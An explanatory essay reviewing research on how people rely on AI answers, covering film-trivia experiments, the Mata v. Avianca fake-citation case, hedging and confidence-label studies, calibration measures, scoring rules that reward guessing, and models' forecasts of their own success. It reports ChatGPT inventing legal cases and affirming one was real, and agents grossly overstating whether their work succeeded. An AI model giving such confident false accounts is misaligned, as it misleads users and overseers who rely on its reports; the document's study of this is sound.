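*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people would admit that they had no answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. The 3,132 participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any question unanswered.

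The researchers chose these questions because the AI got them wrong. Few people write about such details online, so a language model trained mostly on text tends to invent them. Step 3.5 Flash, the model used in the experiments, was wrong almost every time. The results therefore show how people respond to an AI that nearly always misleads them, but don't measure how often AI misleads people in general.

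In the first experiment, people without AI left 36% of the questions unanswered, and people who could consult it left 6%. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the share fell from 44% to 3%. In the three later experiments, people who had no money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Their confidence, measured in one of these experiments, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

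On average across the three later experiments, people with AI gave about 45 more wrong answers per 100 questions than people without it. The averages suggest that about 18 of these replaced right answers, which is clear overreliance, and about 27 replaced blanks.

In these experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues also put money at stake for some participants. These participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. Each cell in the table gives the result without money first, then the result with money.

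| Experiment | Unanswered, no AI | Unanswered, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: AI on request | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| Study 3: AI on request, payment rule shown with every question | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| Study 4: AI answer always shown | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

Financial incentives helped people with AI get a few more answers right, partly because they consulted it less often (for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in Study 3). But they still left far fewer questions blank and gave far fewer right answers than people without AI. Under Study 3's payment rule, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it.

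People with AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average, and under the payment rule anyone more than 50% sure should answer. Choosing to answer therefore made sense given what they believed, even though the belief was mistaken. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the disappearance of "I don't know" can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the advice was usually wrong. This doesn't follow, because participants had no way of knowing that.

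Participants who were used to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.5 Flash had some reason to expect a good answer. When the researchers tried the questions on these systems, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. If the AI had been right, fewer blank answers would have been an improvement, just as they would be if people could look up the answers in a reference book. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether blank answers fall as much when the AI is usually right.

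The experiments also can't measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, because almost none of the answers were right. The results fit the authority view in one respect, since people trusted an AI whose name and record they did not know. They also fit the human-ability view. A person who can discuss a film's plot has usually watched it and seen the uniforms, while a language model may know the plot only from text.

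### Mata v. Avianca

Participants in these experiments had little to lose and no easy way to check the AI's answers. But Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, had a professional duty to check and several weeks to do it. His client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline after a serving cart hit his knee, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. Schwartz had about 30 years of experience but worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to the federal cases he needed. He asked ChatGPT for some, and it invented them. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief citing them and filed it on 1 March 2023.

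In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before and knew of it from press reports and his family. Schwartz testified that he had assumed it was "like a super search engine". Two weeks after the filing, the airline's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz had looked for one of them himself without success, but he supposed that ChatGPT was finding it somewhere and that it might be unpublished. He told the court, "I just never thought it could be made up."

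On this account, Schwartz trusted ChatGPT before he had any experience of it, as the authority view predicts, but he did not describe it as all-knowing. He was mistaken about the kind of error ChatGPT makes. A search engine can miss things or return useless results, but it doesn't write the documents it finds. The invented cases were also hard to spot by the standards we apply to people, because they came with judges' names, docket numbers and detailed facts, and a human researcher who supplies all of these has nearly always read a real case. Schwartz had also confirmed that two of the cases ChatGPT gave him were real.

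Schwartz's testimony needs some caution because he faced punishment and had a reason to present his mistake as innocent. He claimed that until early May he still could not imagine that ChatGPT had invented several cases. Castel rejected this because Schwartz knew by then that neither the airline nor the court could find them. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. He first implied that this reply had reassured him, but later said that it had confirmed his suspicions. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. The record is better evidence of why Schwartz turned to ChatGPT than of why he stood by its answers.

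LoDuca made a similar error without using AI. He read the brief for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years.

### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of similar cases. It contained 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

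The total in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Most involve fake citations, but some involve other invented material. The total excludes fake citations that a lawyer deletes before filing or that nobody in court notices.

The number of cases depends on how many people use AI for filings, how often it invents something, how often they miss it and how often a court catches it. The database shows only the combined result, so it can't be used to calculate how often people follow wrong answers, which Shaw and Nave measured. A rise in the total could come entirely from wider use of AI, even if users had become more careful.

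The same problem affects the recent fall in cases. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and had logged 117 in the fourth when Robert reported the figures. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. If he is right about the cause, users have fewer invented citations to catch but may be no better at catching them.

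Fake citations are also unusually easy to expose, because anyone can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist. Hicks describes mistakes that a lookup would miss, such as citing a real case for a point it doesn't support or conceding an argument that the client could have won. Someone has to read the cited case carefully to catch the first mistake, and a lawyer has to know both the client and the client's case to catch the second.

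## How users respond when a system says it is unsure

The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* and the people guessing at film details got wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones. One remedy is for the system to add an *uncertainty expression*, words or numbers indicating how likely its answer is to be wrong. A user who reads "I'm not sure, but you can probably deduct it" might check that answer and go on accepting the others, or she might become less willing to accept any of the system's answers.

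These reactions look different in the data. Suppose that half of a system's answers are right and that, when it never hedges, users follow 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No hedges** | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| **Hedges make users more selective** | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| **Hedges only make users more doubtful** | 75% | 55% | 20 points |

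Overall acceptance falls in both cases, from 80% to 70% or 65%, so the researcher has to count right and wrong answers separately.

Hedges can make users more selective in two ways. They may prompt people to check, or the system may attach them mainly to wrong answers, which helps even a user who checks nothing. If such a user follows hedged answers less often than plain ones by an amount $d$, the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers she follows is

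$$d\,(h_W - h_R)$$

where $h_W$ and $h_R$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that carry a hedge. If a hedge lowers her acceptance by 30 points, and the system hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, the gap is 12 points. If the system hedges at random, the gap is zero and she is only more doubtful. How well real systems can place their hedges is a separate question from how people react to them.

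### First-person and impersonal hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of hedges on 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions whose answers few lay people would know, and could use any source, including the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and chose the questions so that half of its answers were wrong.

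One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, phrased in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonally for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems like"). The fourth group had no AI. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong, and any improvement had to come from what people did after reading it.

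First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Because the questions had only two possible answers and the AI was right on half of them, these figures also show roughly which answers people followed. A participant is correct if she follows a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so

$$a_R = \text{agreement} + \text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad a_W = \text{agreement} - \text{accuracy} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

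where $a_R$ and $a_W$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that she follows.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct | Right answers followed (calculated) | Wrong answers followed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 95% | 67% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 96% | 60% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 98% | 52% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 83% | 34% |

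(For the group without AI, "followed" means that people happened to give the answer the AI would have given.)

On these figures, first-person hedges led people to follow fewer wrong answers but no fewer right ones. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues likewise attributed the gain in accuracy to less overreliance. The calculated shares are rough because the published percentages are a statistical model's estimates for a typical person and question, not simple averages.

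Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear" had weaker effects, which could be due to chance. But the experiment did not find a significant difference in agreement or accuracy between these and first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure", so it is weak evidence that the first-person wording works better. The two wordings differed clearly only in how willing people were to use the system again. Their willingness on a five-point scale was 2.91 with first-person hedges, 3.36 with impersonal ones and 3.25 with none.

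Some of the improvement probably came from people checking the answers. People in the first-person group reported searching the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Several also wrote that they had opened the AI's linked sources because it sounded unsure.

People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, but they were correct about 70% of the time on both. The hedges therefore led them to reject nearly as many additional right answers as wrong ones, which is what general doubt would produce. People in the first-person group were correct 75.7% of the time on hedged answers and 73.6% on unhedged ones, compared with 63.9% for people who never saw a hedge. Seeing some hedges may have made the first-person group more careful with every answer.

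Even the first-person group did no better than people without AI, who also finished faster. Hedges offset most of the harm done by a system that was wrong half the time, but they didn't make it useful. In its guidance for designers, Microsoft suggests that first-person hedges may reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises testing them with a product's actual users.

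### How much doubt the wording conveys

"I'm not sure" is a strong hedge, and a system could choose a milder one. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people relied on answers with different openings.

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
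| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People clearly distinguish doubt from certainty, but the evidence for finer distinctions is weaker. The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments for each phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would then come from four people.

This steep response is consistent with the view that people treat AI as an authority, since someone who defers to a source may also defer to what it says about its own certainty. How people treat an answer that says nothing about certainty matters more. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, report that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. Readers therefore take an answer as confident when the system doesn't comment on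 its certainty.

Equivalent phrases can also convey different amounts of doubt in different languages. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and gave each person 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Participants saw the question and the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

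People also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in conversation, so readers have more reason to take "I think" as politeness. Language models hedge more in Japanese too. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to state its certainty in Japanese, 59% of its expressions were hedges, but readers discounted them.

Rathi and colleagues measure risk by multiplying how often people rely on strongly worded answers by how often such answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, the result is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. They conclude that the model's extra hedging in Japanese does not protect readers. But their measure covers only strongly worded answers, so it leaves out any benefit from the model giving fewer of them. It also combines reliance rates from geography questions with error rates from a different test. These limits make the comparison of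 overall risk less firm than the finding about how people read hedges.

Participants in both trivia experiments had little to judge except the wording. In the cross-language experiment, they never saw the answer, so they could not reject a reply because it looked wrong. The experiments therefore measured how much doubt a phrase creates but could not test whether it makes people more selective about which answers they rely on.

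Rathi and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee (2025), *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, in which 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with simulated help from a language model. Medium uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than high or low uncertainty. This qualifies Kim and colleagues' finding that strong first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. A milder phrase might keep people careful without putting them off.

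However, Xu and colleagues found this advantage regardless of how accurate the system was. A phrase that raises trust in both good and poor advice doesn't calibrate trust, even if it improves results in a game. To help a user choose between answers, the wording has to vary with how likely each answer is to be right.

### The gap between model confidence and inferred confidence

A language model usually has some internal signal that could guide how it words its uncertainty. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this signal with the confidence readers inferred from the model's prose. For multiple-choice questions, the signal was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

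The researchers then showed 301 people in the United States the questions with the models' explanations, but not their probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

Suppose a model assigns 60% to its answer about the shop owner's home office, but its fluent explanation leads him to infer 85%. If the model's figure is accurate, 40 out of 100 such answers are wrong, while he expects only 15. This difference can change whether he claims the deduction. If a correct deduction would save him $400 and a wrong one would cost him $800, claiming it looks worth $220 on average at 85% confidence but loses $80 at 60%, so he should ask an accountant or leave it out.

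Averaging such gaps over many answers gives a standard measure called expected calibration error. The researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $N$ is the total number, $\text{conf}_m$ is the average confidence in the group and $\text{acc}_m$ is the share that were right. For people who read GPT-3.5's explanations, the error was about 29 points. It was nearly the same for those who rated themselves knowledgeable about a subject and those who did not. The models' own probabilities had much smaller errors.

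Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' explanations did not convey most of the information in their probabilities.

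The size of the calibration gap partly reflects the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover low and high model confidence about evenly, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A person using a chatbot for everyday questions would probably get fewer low-confidence answers, so her high expectations would be less mistaken.

In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to open each explanation with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and to write a long explanation, a short one or a bare statement of the answer. Readers were more confident in the answers when the wording was stronger or the explanation was longer. But people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw only the bare statement.

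Speed, like length, is an accidental cue. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) found that users take fast answers as a sign of confidence. But a chatbot's speed can depend on how busy its servers are, so it may have nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested, for why a model's prose sounds more confident than its probabilities justify. The first is that developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. The second is that a model that has already produced an answer may go on to produce whatever text best supports it.

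### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

To see what better wording could achieve, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the data from their second experiment, keeping only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In this subset, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers of the ordinary explanations did. This is the second route to selectivity, in which people tell answers apart by where the hedges appear.

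No group of participants used a system that matched its wording in this way. People who used such a system throughout might learn to take its hedges more seriously, or they might start treating every "I am sure" as a guarantee.

Matched wording also failed to improve people's own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose an answer after reading the AI's, and they kept the AI's choice 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. Participants who learned that an answer was doubtful still had to rely on their own limited knowledge to find a better one.

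This probably explains why hedges improved accuracy in Kim and colleagues' study but not here. Kim's participants could search the web or read the linked sources, so doubt gave them a reason to look further. A hedge can prevent overreliance only when the user has another way to find the answer. If she doesn't, it can still stop her from acting on a guess or repeating it to others, but a test that requires an answer to every question can't measure this benefit.

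### Confidence labels

Designers can also signal uncertainty outside the text of the answer, with a label or a percentage. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such "factuality indicators" on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and had either no indicator or one of five kinds, including a high or low confidence label, a figure of 85% or 30%, and a row of source icons.

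Participants rated how accurate the answer seemed on a five-point scale. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.77 when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The indicator therefore affected ratings as much as the answer's correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned it without regard to correctness. Its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so it changed how much people doubted the answers without making them better at doubting the wrong ones.

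Participants saw a static screenshot and had nothing to decide, so few had a reason to look anything up. The experiment therefore tests only a label's immediate effect, not whether it would prompt people to check in real use. It is weak evidence against uncertainty indicators that a system places accurately.

Interviews with eight young AI users showed that people also interpret confidence percentages differently. Some took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings in the same interview. As Warren and colleagues point out, someone who reads 85% as "already verified" will check less than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

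In a survey of 1,000 American users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 77% said so about legal matters. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked its answers. They more often searched online or read its sources.

### Clarifying questions

Many assistants now ask a question or two before they answer. These questions also signal uncertainty, but about what the user wants rather than about the facts. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such questions affect the user's scrutiny afterwards.

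In one study, 180 people faced everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant then saw three recommendations, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. In the smart-lock task, for example, the assistant might recommend a lock that the user could install herself, as she wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive when she needed it within one.

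| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions raised acceptance of correct recommendations by 15 points and of faulty ones by 13. People became more accepting overall rather than more doubtful, and hardly any better at telling good recommendations from bad. They were also more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better, though their general trust in it did not change.

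Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant used people's answers to tailor its recommendations, while people who were asked no questions got options that might not suit them. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the paragraph containing the error, the difference in acceptance between the groups was not statistically significant. The difference in how often people pointed out the error was not significant either.

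A comparison within the group that answered questions gives stronger evidence of lost scrutiny, because everyone in it received tailored recommendations. These participants accepted 60% of the flawed recommendations when the error concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. They also pointed out the error less often (23% compared with 37%). Having discussed installation with the assistant, they seem to have assumed that it had got installation right. People make the same assumption about a shop assistant who asks good questions, but a shop assistant's questions usually do show that they were listening to the whole request.

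### Standing notices

Chatbots commonly display a fixed notice that they can make mistakes. The notice appears with every answer, so $h_W$ and $h_R$ are both 100% and the gap in the formula is zero. The notice can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only by prompting them to check, and it gives them no reason to check one answer before another.

The notice also repeats what most regular users already know. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% said they had come across false or inaccurate chatbot answers in the previous month, though a third of those said it happened rarely. A general warning might help a newcomer more, but its content still matters. Steven Schwartz knew that a search engine could fail to find a case, so he might have taken "can make mistakes" to mean only that. A notice that the system sometimes invents court cases would have warned him about the error he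 didn't expect.

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, both versions of the medical answer ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional, but one gave the usual starting dose of 100 mg twice a day and the other gave 500 mg. Because the caution was the same in both, it couldn't help readers tell which answer gave the usual dose. Participants trusted medical answers somewhat less than gardening ones, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the caution from that of the subject.

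### The cost of admitting doubt

The main objection to uncertainty expressions is that they reduce trust when the system is right. One participant in the experiment by Kim and colleagues found the hedging AI too "non-committal" to trust. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Those who think people already use AI too little would consider this a serious drawback.

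How much harm a system does by hedging correct answers depends on what the user does with a hedged answer. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right, and hedges half of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. It then hedges 25 wrong answers and 38 right ones. A user who discards every hedged answer avoids 25 errors but loses 38 good answers. If she looks them up instead, she keeps the good answers and finds an error every two or three checks, compared with about one in twenty if she had no hedges to guide her.

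Her remaining risk comes from the 937 answers without a hedge, about 25 of which are wrong. She may check these less than before because she has seen the system hedge others. Designers therefore have to consider how users will come to interpret unhedged answers as well as hedged ones.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala et al., 2023) gives the main reply to the objection that admitting doubt loses users' trust. In a betting game, people repeatedly decided how far to trust an AI that stated its confidence. Even a few confident errors damaged their trust and their results, and recovery was slow. On this evidence, a system that hides its doubts to keep users' trust may lose more of it later.

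The experiment by Warren and colleagues suggests a similar but smaller effect. After rating the chatbot, participants learned whether its answer was right. Trust fell by 1.42 points on the five-point scale when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. Across right and wrong answers, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors reduce trust more than unconfident correct answers do, and that designers may do better with cautious indicators. But the high-confidence indicator had also raised people's expectations, so part of the larger fall may only have reversed that increase. Participants saw only one answer each, so the experiment could not show whether trust recovers.

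The reply also depends on users finding out about the errors, as they did almost at once in both experiments. If the shop owner's assistant is confidently wrong about his home office, he may not learn of it for years. Until then, the error won't lower his trust in the assistant, whereas an honest "I'm not sure" might have sent him to an accountant that evening.

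## Whether AI systems can tell what they do not know

An "I'm not sure" from the shop owner's assistant helps him only if it tends to accompany wrong answers. The first thing to check is the assistant's *model calibration*, or how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, system A | Right, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 35 (70%) |
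| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) |

System A is perfectly calibrated. System B is overconfident by 20 points in both rows, but a user who learned this could subtract 20 points and get useful estimates, because B's more confident answers are right more often. A system that said "75%" every time and was right on 75 of the 100 answers would also be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check. Researchers, including Steyvers and colleagues, therefore also measure separation, which is how often a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

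The shop owner may need his assistant to judge whether an answer about his home office is right, whether an agent can do the job before he lets it rebuild his stock records, and whether the agent did what it claims once it reports that it has finished. The first two judgments require estimating a probability. The third mostly requires describing events already recorded in the agent's log, so a system could do it well even if it estimated probabilities poorly.

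### Why training can reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues trace invented facts to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that the model can learn from many examples, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can only memorise it. They prove that if a model fits its training text well, the share of such facts it gets wrong should be at least about as large as the share that appear only once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. A model that always answered "I don't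 know" would avoid these errors, but it would fail to imitate the text.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a chance $p$ of being right, guessing is worth on average

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

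If declining to answer scores zero and wrong answers lose no points, any guess that might be right raises a model's expected score. On 100 questions where its best guess is 20% likely to be right, a model that guesses scores about 20 points and gives about 80 wrong answers, while a model that says it doesn't know scores zero.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs $k$ points. Guessing beats declining only if

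$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 3/4, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The 20% guess now loses 2.2 points on average, while an 80% guess still gains 0.2. A tester who wants a threshold of $t$ should set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. (The paper's text gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two-thirds.)

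Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to include the confidence threshold in their instructions. A tester could then raise it and see whether the model declines more often and makes fewer errors, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may score "I don't know" below an answer with invented details.

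The arithmetic is certain, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues have since published the argument in the peer-reviewed journal *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). How much of a given system's guessing comes from test scores is harder to establish, because it depends on how closely its developers train towards them. Developers can resist the incentive, since OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5, which the company released while most tests still rewarded guessing.

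No single penalty suits every user either. The shop owner could save $400 or lose $800 on his home office, so the penalty is 2 and the threshold is two-thirds. If he wants names for a new product, a bad suggestion does him almost no harm, so he would rather have the guess.

### The AA-Omniscience index

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs an index that tests models on difficult facts in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no deduction for declining to answer. In the terms above, the penalty is one point and the threshold is 50%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the index, gives the same reason for penalizing wrong answers as Kalai and colleagues, that tests which reward guessing keep models hallucinating.

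When the index appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero, led by Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 13. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 13 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

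Models reach similar scores in different ways. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate $h$, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. If $a$ is the share it got right, then

$$\text{net score} = a - h(1-a)$$

From the published figures, this gives the rest of each model's results.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
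|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the index. But when it does not have the right answer, it gives a wrong one about 70% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1 scores higher than Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. With a three-point penalty, Carbon would score 45 and Fable 5.1 would score 2.

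A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining many questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it cannot have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. It must have declined or only partly answered at least half of them.

Artificial Analysis includes both measures in its overall ranking of models. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who keeps a public gallery of model scores, gives the weights as 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. The greater weight on accuracy doesn't necessarily favor guessing, because the hallucination rate is a share of only the questions a model did not get right, so each wrong answer changes it more than if it were a share of the whole test. If the ranking simply adds the two measures with these weights, an extra guess would raise Carbon's total only if it were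 more than about 59% likely to be right.

The index measures recall, but many assistants can also search the web. Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model must still guess or decline when its search finds nothing.

### Predicting success on a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most could tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, and only Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

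In a second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row. It could accept or decline each one, earning a dollar for each success and losing a dollar for each failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. On average, a model that accepted everything would earn nothing, and one that knew its limits perfectly would earn $4.50. After each accepted job, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

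Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing. All the models made fairly sensible choices given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high. Sonnet 3.5 earned more mainly because it turned down more work, and it hardly improved at picking out the jobs it could do.

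Barkan and colleagues tested whether models forecast their own success better once they have started a task. They had ten models try to fix real software problems, with up to 70 actions each, and asked for a new estimate of the chance of success after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start.

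These results come from models no newer than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first two experiments, the researchers switched off the models' written reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast. Rabanser and colleagues, who tested models up to mid-2026, found that stated confidence was coming closer to actual success, so the gap has probably narrowed.

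The gap between AI systems' confidence and their actual success was still wide in February 2026. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent reviewing finished work estimated the chance of success at 77% on average, but only 22% of the attempts had succeeded. Calibration tended to be best when the researchers told the agent to look for bugs. Users may therefore learn more by asking an assistant what is wrong with its code than by asking whether the code works.

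A system can also recognise hard tasks without being able to tell how a particular attempt will go. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separated these abilities by running two small Qwen models several times on simulated household chores. When a successful and a failed attempt came from different chores, the models' confidence in the first few steps was higher for the successful one about 83% of the time. When both attempts were at the same chore, the figure was 61% for the smaller model and 46% for the larger, which is no better than guessing. Over whole attempts, counting the steps taken so far predicted failure better than the models' confidence did.

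The models were small and had no training for this, and only about 20 chores had the mix of successes and failures that the comparison needs. But many real tasks also have mixed results, including about a third of the tasks that METR gave GPT-5 near its time horizon. On these tasks, a user cannot tell from a general warning that the task is hard whether a particular attempt has worked.

### Reporting on finished work

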